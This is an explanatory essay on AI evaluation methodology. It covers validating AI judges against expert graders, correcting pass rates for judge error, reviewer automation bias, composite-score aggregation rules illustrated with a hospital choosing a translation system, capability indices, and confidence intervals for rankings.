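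### Testing the experts first, then the judge

A judge can't be shown to match expert opinion until someone has shown that there is an expert opinion to match. A sound check therefore runs in this order:

1. Experts write down the grading standards and try them out on real outputs.
2. At least two other experts grade the same sample. They see neither each other's grades nor the judge's.
3. The evaluator measures how well these experts agree. If they agree poorly, the authors of the standards look for ambiguities, revise them and test them on a new sample.
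4. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements, which gives one reference grade per output.
5. The judge grades outputs that nobody used to tune it, and the evaluator compares its grades with the reference.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, used much the same procedure to build judges of AI answers about the news. Two experts sorted the sources cited in the answers into six types, and agreed with an alpha of 0.83 on a fresh test set. They also marked which sources were state-controlled, with an alpha of 0.69, just above the target of 0.67. A judge that an AI coding tool built using the experts' standards detected bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 for a judge the same tool built without them.

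For the judge's agreement with the experts, Goldfarb and colleagues set a target of F1 above 0.70. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's flags that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The stated justification for the target is "moderate agreement for most everyday tasks", which is a weak basis for a high-stakes decision. If 100 of 1,000 chatbot answers are dangerous, a judge that flags 100 answers, 70 of them correctly, has an F1 of 0.70 and misses 30 dangerous answers.

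A much worse judge can also get a high weighted F1 score. Goldfarb and colleagues' main F1 results are averages over the categories, weighted by how common each category is. On the same 1,000 answers, a judge that passed everything would have a weighted F1 of 0.85 without catching a single dangerous answer. Its unweighted average would be 0.47. Their own judges did far better than this, with weighted scores of 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for political neutrality. Even so, when the source-type judge's grades were combined into one score per answer, as a dashboard would show them, they matched the experts' only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.37).

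When the stakes are high, a decision-maker should limit the share of dangerous outputs that the judge may pass, and make sure the expert sample has enough dangerous outputs to test whether the judge meets that limit. A judge that catches all 20 dangerous outputs in a sample could still miss up to about 14% of them in general. Where scores decide deployment or legal compliance, Caban also proposes a stricter standard for agreement between raters, an alpha of at least 0.80. The experts' agreement of 0.69 on state control and 0.72 on neutrality would fall short of that.

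### When the experts disagree

Sometimes the check fails at the third step. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI answers on eight five-point scales. The answers responded to invented messages written as if from people with mental-health problems. Agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicidal thoughts and hallucinations.

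The intraclass correlation is also low when the answers are all about equally good, so the psychiatrists disagreed somewhat less than these figures suggest. On most scales, the average ratings of the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists were less than one point apart. But the gap was 1.69 points on the scale for how clearly the chatbot stated its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 because the chatbot rarely reminded users that it was an AI. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. This psychiatrist gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2.

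If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and the other gives a 2, the average is 3, a score neither thinks is right. A judge that matches the average reproduces a standard nobody chose, and we would learn nothing about safety from its high agreement with that average. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would not settle whether a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI. Whoever is responsible for the product has to decide that and put the decision in the rubric.

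Experts can agree well on narrower questions. *VERA-MH* (2026) tests how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its developers cut down the questions and arranged them as a flow chart, and clinicians who used the flow chart reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) reports that agreement was 0.76 when the researchers added GPT-4o as another rater. This shows that clinicians and an AI judge can apply the same rules consistently, though someone who disputes the rules could still reject the score.

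Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for each scale and stating which clinical outlook the ratings reflect. They also suggest that the kinds of answer on which experts disagree should go to a person or trigger more cautious behaviour. For example, a hospital could approve a chatbot for questions on which its clinicians agree and route messages about self-harm to staff.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's mistakes

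Once experts have graded a sample, an evaluator can estimate how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. These two rates make it possible to correct the judge's overall result. The observed pass rate is a mixture of good outputs that pass and bad outputs that pass. Solving for the share of good outputs gives:

$$\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - \text{false pass rate}}{\text{true-positive pass rate} - \text{false pass rate}}$$

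The true-positive pass rate is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and the false pass rate is the share of bad outputs that it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Suppose an AI judge passes 98% of good outputs and 50% of bad ones. If it passes 88% of a system's outputs, the share that is actually good is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or about 79%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 792 would be good. The judge would pass about 776 of those and 104 of the 208 bad ones, for a total of 880, which matches the 88% pass rate. The judge's results imply a 12% failure rate, but the actual rate is about 21%.

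The corrected number is less certain than the raw one because the judge's error rates are estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for a 95% confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the judge graded 1,000 outputs and the experts graded 100 good and 100 bad ones, the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 86% to 90%, a range that excludes the corrected number.

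A judge this lenient may not be worth using to estimate a pass rate. If experts graded 200 randomly chosen outputs themselves, their estimate would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points, which is better than the corrected figure. Lee and colleagues likewise found that human labels were more informative when used directly, for all seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, a collection of users' votes between pairs of models. On an easier benchmark, using a judge was more informative. Even a lenient judge can be worth using if the evaluator reuses its error rates for many later tests.

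Reusing an AI judge's measured error rates on new data assumes that those rates still hold. The share of good outputs may change, but the judge must pass the same proportion of good outputs as before, and the same proportion of bad ones. Those proportions can change when the outputs get longer, the topic changes or a different model writes the outputs.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's scores made a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge passed Qwen's right answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but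 for Gemma the difference was only 9 points. The correction formula divides by this difference, so when it is small, any error in the rates is greatly magnified.

Fiedler advises having people grade a sample from each model and reporting the judge's error rates for each model. A correction method that used separate samples did put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 5. If a judge can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the evaluator should make a weaker claim or find a better judge. The correction also treats the experts' grades as correct, so it can't fix a score like the psychiatrists' ratings of how well a chatbot states its limits.

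### What happens when people review automated verdicts

Many organisations have staff review an AI judge's verdicts instead of grading from scratch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar arrangement with 2,784 people in the US. Participants saw tables from company reports and a greenhouse gas emissions figure presented as "according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors.

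Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. This difference in accuracy disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Whether the extra work does harm therefore depends on whether missing an error is worse than rejecting a correct figure. If it is, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

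A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but this is only a correlation, based on attitude scores for fewer than half of the participants. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. A reviewer without expertise is likely to miss the same kind of mistake in an AI judge's verdict. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people better or worse.

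*The harsh verdict gets a pass*, by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, reports an experiment comparing AI advice with human advice. In it, 1,339 Greek teachers graded student work after seeing a recommended grade of 5 out of 10 from either a colleague or an algorithm. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' grades were 22% further from the right one if they believed the advice came from an algorithm. When the work deserved a 2, the source made no measurable difference. The teachers deferred to the algorithm despite having a low opinion of AI grading. Experts who grade a sample to measure an AI judge's error rates should therefore finish grading before they see its verdicts, or the judge will look more accurate than it is.

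## Taking a composite score apart

Even a well-checked test or judge gives a score for only one metric, and most decisions depend on several, so evaluators often combine metrics into a composite score. They have to choose the metrics, put them on a common scale, weight them and pick an aggregation rule. Each step involves a judgement about what matters, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell what the evaluators decided.

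Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to translate discharge instructions, which tell patients going home what medicines to take and when to seek help. It tests three systems, on scales from 0 to 1:

| | Fluency | Meaning kept | Documents free of clinically important error | Accuracy in the worst-served language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| System B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
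| System C | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A's translations are the most fluent, but 30 in every 100 contain a clinically important error, such as a wrong dose, compared with 14 for B and 15 for C. The mean of the four metrics is 0.87 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.83 for C. A hospital that bought A because it had the highest mean would send home more than twice as many translations with these errors as it would with B.

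### The choices before the arithmetic

The hospital could have counted sentences instead of documents. If each document has 20 sentences and each faulty one has a single wrong sentence, then 98.5% of A's sentences and 99.3% of B's are right. The gap between them shrinks from 16 points to less than one. Both counts are accurate, but a patient takes home a whole document, and one wrong dose is enough to do harm. Lonkar (2026) makes a similar complaint about software that reads invoices and bank statements in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. The usual metric for such software, the character error rate, weights a wrong letter in a paragraph about the same as a misread digit in an amount of money.

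Evaluators also leave metrics out, sometimes for practical reasons. HELM Lite is a Stanford benchmark with ten sets of tasks in subjects such as law, medicine and translation. Its larger predecessor measured calibration and included a test of information retrieval. HELM Lite dropped the first because many newer models did not reveal their probabilities, and the second because it was very expensive to run (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023). A hospital that needs a well-calibrated model therefore can't use a HELM Lite ranking to check for calibration, however evaluators combine the remaining metrics.

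The next step is to put the metrics on a common scale. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how one public leaderboard does this. The leaderboard subtracts the score expected from random guessing and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a system with a raw score of 85% gets 80 and one with 70% gets 60. This is reasonable, since the first 25 points take no ability. But rescaling also widens the gap between the two systems from 15 points to 20, which has the same effect on an average as giving the test a third more weight.

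The weights determine how much a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another. This offsetting is called compensation. With equal weights, one point of fluency counts as much as one point of error-free documents. A is 16 points worse than B at avoiding clinically important errors but a combined 24 points better on the other three metrics, so it has the higher mean. A hospital that chooses by the mean accepts this trade, though few clinicians would if asked directly.

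People with different needs would also choose different weights. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, study rankings that turn users' votes between pairs of models into one quality score per model. They argue that such a ranking can systematically misrepresent users who favour fundamentally different behaviour. The hospital's patients who speak the worst-served language, for example, might put all the weight on that metric. Since no set of weights is obviously right, the hospital should at least check whether other reasonable weights would change the winner.

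### Means, minimums and the rules between them

Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for a system's scores on $n$ metrics and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for weights that add up to 1. The weighted mean is

$$M = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i$$

The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

$$G = \prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,w_i}$$

The minimum, which gives a weakest-link score, ignores everything except the lowest result:

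$$L = \min(s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

The ordered weighted average first sorts the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge \dots \ge s_{(n)}$, and then applies the weights by position:

$$O = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_{(i)}$$

Here the last weight goes to whichever metric the system did worst on, which may be fluency for one system and errors for another. Equal weights give the ordinary mean, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum. Gilda and Gilda describe the range with a pessimism parameter:

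$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(n-i)\,w_i$$

A composite score's pessimism is 0 if only the best result counts, 0.5 if all results count equally and 1 if only the worst counts. Weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, applied in order from the best result to the worst, give a pessimism of 0.67.

The table applies these rules to the three translation systems, with equal weights for the two means. It also includes the mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other systems that a system wins, averaged over the metrics:

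| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.830 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.830 | A |
| Mean win rate | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 | A |
| Ordered weighted average (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.822 | B |
| Minimum | 0.700 | 0.820 | 0.800 | B |

C never beats B, because B is better on every metric (B dominates C). The disagreement is over A.

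Evaluators sometimes choose the geometric mean to penalise weaknesses. It falls to zero if any score is zero, but for scores like these it is barely stricter than the ordinary mean. Under the ordinary mean, B would overtake A only if A's share of error-free documents fell below 0.62. Under the geometric mean, the threshold is 0.66.

The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores, is a little stricter still. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle long texts, uses it by default. A model with category scores of 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper prints 50.6, apparently by mistake). When *ATLAS* re-ranked 26 models with the arithmetic and geometric means, no model moved more than three places. A hospital worried about errors is therefore unlikely to gain much by switching from one kind of mean to another.

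The geometric mean is easier to justify when metrics differ in size or units. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines the energy that models use on seven benchmarks. In a plain sum, the benchmarks with the longest answers would dominate. With the geometric mean, each benchmark contributes between 9% and 20%, fairly close to an equal share of 14%. Doubling the number of questions in one benchmark would increase every model's geometric mean by the same factor, so the ranking would not change.

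Liang and colleagues solved the same problem for HELM Lite with the mean win rate. They considered it "dubious semantically" to average metrics that measure different things, whereas a win means the same thing on any scale. The mean win rate also makes a ranking harder to manipulate. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), rigging the top of a ranking based on 24 tasks typically requires manipulating 21 of them under the mean win rate, but only 13 under the arithmetic mean.

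The mean win rate does not reflect the size of a win, so A's 16-point deficit on dangerous errors lowers its score no more than a one-point deficit would. The result also depends on which other systems are in the comparison, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital added two more systems with the same scores as C, B would lead A by 0.81 to 0.75. A supplier could exploit this by choosing which rivals to include.

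B would overtake A if the hospital gave a little more weight to each system's lowest score. The ordinary mean gives that score 25% of the weight. If the hospital raised this to 36% and split the rest equally among the other scores, the two systems would tie, and B would win at any higher weight.

Gilda and Gilda suggest choosing a rule by asking whether failure on one metric undermines the meaning of another. If it does, they recommend using the minimum by default. This fits clinical errors and fluency, since a fluent translation with the wrong dose is still dangerous, perhaps more so because nothing about it looks wrong. If two metrics fail independently, as in their example of performance in English and in Spanish, Gilda and Gilda would let good results add up. That advice seems wrong for a hospital, because a Spanish-speaking patient gains nothing from excellent performance in English.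 The choice of rule should therefore also depend on whether the good and bad results affect the same people.

### Why a weighted mean can hide a failure

System A is an example of what Lonkar calls compensatory masking. Lonkar proves that, whatever positive weights an evaluator gives to two or more metrics, a weighted mean can rank a system first even if it is worse on a critical metric.

Two imaginary systems are enough for the proof. The first has a perfect score on every metric except the critical one, where it scores zero, so its composite equals the combined weight of the other metrics. With four equally weighted metrics, that is 0.75. The second system scores 0.74 on every metric, so its composite is 0.74 and it ranks below the first. If the critical metric is the share of documents free of dangerous errors, the higher-ranked system makes dangerous errors in every document, while the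 other makes them in 26%. The argument also works with different weights, as long as the second system's uniform score is slightly below the combined weight of the non-critical metrics.

Giving the critical metric more weight reduces the problem without removing it. If the critical metric has weight $w$, system A will still rank above B whenever

$$\text{A's deficit on the critical metric} < \frac{1-w}{w} \times \text{A's average lead on the others}$$

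In the hospital's example $w$ is 0.25, so the mean can hide a deficit on dangerous errors of up to three times the average lead on the other three metrics. A's average lead over B on those three is 8 points, so A could be up to 24 points worse on dangerous errors before losing first place. If the critical metric had a weight of 0.9, an 8-point lead could hide a deficit of less than one point.

Using the minimum stops a high score on one metric from offsetting a low score on another, but it can also rank the less safe system first. Suppose system D has a fluency of 0.78 and 95% of its documents are free of dangerous errors. Its minimum is at most 0.78, so it ranks below B, which scores 0.82, even though B makes nearly three times as many dangerous errors. The minimum treats every metric as equally important, but a hospital may care much more about one of them.

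Lonkar concludes that a composite may be used to rank systems once they have met separate limits on critical errors, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them. The hospital could set a minimum for error-free documents and compare means only among the systems that meet it.

### A ranking of 54 models by their weakest result

To show on real data how much the aggregation rule matters, Gilda and Gilda ranked the 54 models in the published HELM Lite results twice, by mean and by weakest-link score. The two top fives had no model in common, and one model moved 21 places. The full rankings were still fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. Gilda and Gilda interpret the result as a difference between models that excel on easy tests and models that do not collapse on the hardest ones.

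A less interesting explanation is that the translation scenario uses BLEU-4, while most HELM Lite scenarios use accuracy or a similar measure. BLEU compares short runs of words in the machine's translation with those in a human translation. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, so a good translation can share few of these runs with the human one. A BLEU score of 26 out of 100 doesn't mean that 26% of the sentences are right. Liang and colleagues themselves warn readers to take the translation result "with a grain of salt".

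*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (Hasan, Babar and colleagues, 2025) lists the best score that any model on the leaderboard had reached in each scenario by May 2025. The best score was 26.2 in translation, 50.2 in answering factual questions from memory, and between 75.7 and 97.2 in the other eight scenarios. So no model could have a weakest-link score above 26.2. If a model scored above 26.2 on the other nine scenarios, as strong models would be expected to, its weakest-link score is its translation score. At least near the top, the second ranking therefore ranks models by their translation score, which is measured in BLEU.

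Ranking models by their lowest score gives an odd result. The model with the best BLEU score was Palmyra X V3, from the company WRITER, which was already on the leaderboard in 2023. WRITER's *HELM benchmark findings showcase Palmyra LLMs as leader in production-ready generative AI* (2024) gives its scores in six other scenarios, ranging from 0.684 to 0.938. Unless it did very badly in one of the three scenarios that WRITER doesn't mention, it ranks first, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A hospital would learn from this ranking that Palmyra's translations resembled the reference translations, but almost nothing about the model's weaknesses.

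The mean has the opposite fault and gives too little weight to scenarios where every model scores low. No model scores above 26.2 in translation, so it can add at most 2.6 points to a mean over ten scenarios, while a scenario with scores up to 97 can add 9.7. Someone who needs a translator would find that translation hardly affects the ranking by mean but largely determines the other ranking.

Gilda and Gilda also re-ranked 22 models on HELM Capabilities, which has five benchmarks and no BLEU score. The old and new top fives shared four models, and the largest move was eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That is a real weakness, but no model scored above 0.46, so the weakest-link ranking here probably mostly reflects skill at advanced mathematics. The results support the claim that the choice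 of rule can change a ranking a great deal, but not the claim that models with high means tend to have dangerous weaknesses.

A weakest-link score makes sense only if a given number is equally bad on every metric. An evaluator could get closer to this by dividing each score by a competent professional's score on the same test. For example, if human translators typically scored 30 on BLEU, a system that scored 26 would get 0.87, and translation might no longer be its weakest result.

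The minimum can also expose failures that the mean hides. Hasan and colleagues deliberately cheated on HELM Lite by training tiny models on the public test questions for nine of its ten scenarios. One of these models averages 83.7 over the ten scenarios, whereas a hypothetical model that matched the best genuine result in every scenario would average only 76.7. The tiny model scored zero on the scenario it wasn't trained on, so its weakest-link score is zero. A buyer who asks for the lowest component as well as the mean would have reason to investigate.

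### Evidence tiers and expiry dates

A composite usually mixes strong and weak evidence. The hospital might get its error figures from clinicians who checked every document and its fluency figures from an AI judge. Gilda and Gilda propose labelling each score with the kind of evidence behind it, what it applies to and when it expires. They also propose a ceiling for each kind of evidence, meaning the most that it can contribute however good the result:

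| Tier | Kind of evidence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | AI judge or crowd annotation | 0.70 |
| F1 | Structured rubric or automatic metric | 0.85 |
| F2 | Controlled human evaluation or A/B test | 0.95 |
| F3 | Mathematical proof | 1.00 |

The labels are useful, but the ceilings could do harm. If an AI judge graded fluency, the ceiling would reduce all three systems' fluency scores to 0.70. Each system's weakest-link score would then be 0.70, and would no longer show the difference between 30 dangerous documents in 100 and 14. A ceiling treats doubt about a measurement as if it were evidence that the system is worse. The number 0.70 is also hard to justify. Gilda and Gilda base it partly on a study of how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what they computed, which is different from how accurately they grade. A ceiling of 0.70 is too low for the best AI judges and may be too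 high for a poor one. It would be better to print the tier next to the score and leave the score unchanged.

The proposed expiry dates also depend on the type of evidence. A crowd annotation might be valid for weeks, a controlled study for months and a formal proof indefinitely. An expired score would count as uncertain, not disproved, until someone repeated the test. Gilda and Gilda have not yet tested how quickly scores lose their value, though they cite work suggesting that overlap with training data makes a public test's scores meaningless after six to twelve months. They recognise that a team could keep renewing its dates by running the same test again. If the benchmark were contaminated, the renewed score would still be unreliable. Expiry should also depend on events, such as a vendor replacing the model behind its product.

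### How a capability index estimates ability

A mean over benchmarks is fair only if every system took the same ones, because a developer could raise a model's mean by skipping the hard tests. Epoch AI's capability index avoids this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method, which they applied to about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Each model $m$ has an ability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. In its simplest form, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

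$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Much weaker models score near zero (or near the level of guessing, on a multiple-choice test), and much stronger ones near 100%. For example, if two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 should score 90% on the one with a difficulty of 128 and 40% on the one with a difficulty of 154. Either score alone could lead to the same estimate of the model's ability.

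A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values whose expected scores come closest to all the observed ones. This works because the tests overlap. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 put them on the same scale, which makes it possible to compare the difficulty of benchmarks 1 and 3. New results can therefore slightly change a model's estimated ability even if nobody has retested it.

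A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 for convenience, so a score of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Going from IQ 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The objection doesn't affect the models' ranking, but it weakens claims such as "progress was twice as fast this year" and any safety decision that depends on them.

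### What one number captures and what it misses

A single scale works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so data covering several years make benchmarks look more alike. A buyer is usually choosing among models from the same few months, for which the correlations may be lower.

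Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for what the single scale misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then the best sum for what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and its largest weights were all positive. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. The two components might reflect one deep ability plus some specialisation, or they might mean only that developers work on many abilities at once because customers want them all. If so, a high general score would be weak evidence about a task that no developer has worked on.

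Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index even if it is excellent in its own field. For example, a small model built only for medical translation could be a good choice for the hospital and still rank far down the index. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

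Other researchers estimate several abilities from the start. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual approach, which comes from the design of exams for people. Each model has several abilities instead of one, and each question has loadings that describe how much it draws on each.

One four-ability version of the Epoch index includes groups of people as well as models. The four abilities that emerged were solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering older types of benchmark question. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both. The four-ability version predicted scores the researchers had held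 back much better than a version with one ability.

Splitting a composite score into separate abilities makes the results depend more on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities. The runs produced the same set only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. The ability to answer older questions is also partly an artifact of the data, because nobody had run those benchmarks on the newest models. And a model can still make up for weakness in one ability with strength in another on the same benchmark.

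*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies the approach to individual questions. It analysed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten of which evaluators use to measure safety. Without using the benchmarks' labels, the method found two main abilities, general reasoning and safety. Most benchmarks matched their labels, but BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators commonly count as a safety benchmark, did not. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety, so a low score may show that a model confused the people in a story, not that it relied on a stereotype.

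WMDP, which tests for dangerous knowledge, was also more closely related to reasoning than to safety, but in the opposite direction. Models score high if they lack the knowledge or refuse to share it, and better reasoners scored lower. A "safety score" that averages BBQ and WMDP therefore combines one number that tends to rise as models get better at reasoning with another that tends to fall. The average might hardly change between a weak model and a strong one, and a regulator could mistake this for stable safety.

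The abilities such a method finds depend on which benchmarks go into it. If Ai2 had included ten translation benchmarks instead of ten safety benchmarks, safety would probably not have emerged as one of the abilities. The analysis also covers only models from March 2025 or earlier.

### When a composite helps

A buyer comparing 20 systems on ten metrics has 200 numbers to read and will probably simplify them, perhaps by looking only at the metrics they recognise or the ones a supplier shows them. WRITER's announcement reports results for seven of the ten HELM Lite scenarios and mostly gives Palmyra's rank among models "in production", although GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. A composite score leaves less room for this kind of selection if its formula is published and was fixed before the results came in.

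Averaging also reduces noise. If nine benchmarks each have an independent random error of about 3 points, their mean has an error of about 1 point. Errors with a common cause do not cancel. If the same AI judge graded all nine benchmarks and favours formatted answers, the mean will have the same bias. Plain averages also work well for some purposes. Ai2 found that a benchmark's average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at predicting how models would rank on new questions from that benchmark.

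Noise tends to pull the minimum below the lowest true score. Suppose a system's true score is 0.85 on each of four metrics, and the hospital measures each one on a separate set of about 140 documents. The lowest of the four results will be about 0.82 on average, purely by chance. With ten metrics it would be about 0.80. A system can therefore look weaker just because it was tested on more metrics, so comparing systems by their lowest scores is fair only if they were tested on the same metrics with similar sample sizes.

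The best argument for a capability index is that it allows comparison over time. On an old benchmark, all current models may score close to 100%, and on a new one the models of 2023 would score close to zero, so neither can show how much models have improved. An index links the two using results from the models and benchmarks in between. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it reliably detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Governments and AI companies have good reason to want such a warning. The hospital has to choose among A, B and C this month, so it needs the four columns of its own table far more than an index.

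## Testing whether a ranking is firm

The order of the hospital's three translation systems depends on the aggregation rule. It may also depend on which documents the hospital tested, how it weighted the metrics and which competitors it included. A decision-maker can check these last three factors with little more than a spreadsheet before acting on a rank, provided the evaluator supplies results for individual test cases as well as averages.

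### Sampling error

System B translated 86% of documents without a clinically important error. If the hospital tested 200 documents, another 200 would probably give a slightly different figure, because some batches contain more difficult documents than others. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ cases, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

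For B this gives 0.86 ± 0.05, or about 0.81 to 0.91. If the hospital repeated the test many times with new documents, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain B's true rate. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many documents.

The interval is 0.64 to 0.76 for system A and 0.80 to 0.90 for system C. A is clearly worse than the other two at avoiding dangerous errors. B's one-point lead over C could easily be luck.

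The formula assumes that the documents are independent. Suppose the 200 documents are ten versions each of 20 templates, and a system gets either all versions of a template right or all of them wrong. The hospital then has only 20 independent results, and B's interval runs from about 0.71 to 1. The formula also fails for scores near 100%. If a system gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, although a system that fails one time in ten would get all 20 right 12% of the time. Statistical software offers other intervals, such as Wilson's, for scores near 100%.

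A rank also needs more caution than a single score because the system in first place often got lucky. If 20 equally good systems with a true rate of 0.86 each translated a separate set of 200 documents, the best result would be about 0.91 on average.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

If two systems translate the same documents, the hospital can compare them document by document. Such a paired comparison removes the luck that both systems share, since a difficult batch lowers both scores. Suppose B's supplier offers an update, and both versions translate the same 200 documents:

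| | Update right | Update wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **B right** | 169 | 3 |
| **B wrong** | 12 | 16 |

The update got 181 documents right and B got 172. The two versions did equally well on 185 documents, so only the other 15 help to decide between them, and the update won 12 of those. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is evidence of a real difference even though their separate intervals, 0.86 to 0.95 and 0.81 to 0.91, overlap, which people often take to mean that there is none.

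Writing $b$ for the documents that only the update got right and $c$ for those that only B got right, the 95% interval for the difference is approximately

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The resulting interval for the update's lead is 0.8 to 8.2 percentage points. If the two versions had translated separate sets of documents, the interval would run from −1.8 to 10.8 and would not rule out a tie.

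Even with pairing, the hospital can't rule out a tie between B and C. If B got seven documents right that C got wrong, and C got five right that B got wrong, the interval for B's lead is −2.4 to 4.4 points. If the lead stayed at one point and the systems still disagreed on 6% of documents, ruling out a tie would take about 2,300 documents, or about 9,500 per system without pairing. The hospital would do better to call B and C tied on this metric and choose between them on other grounds.

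A tie means that the test could not separate the systems, and they may still differ. To treat them as equal for practical purposes, the hospital has to decide how large a difference would matter. An interval of −2.4 to 4.4 justifies treating them as equal if only differences above 5 points matter, but not if a difference of 2 points does.

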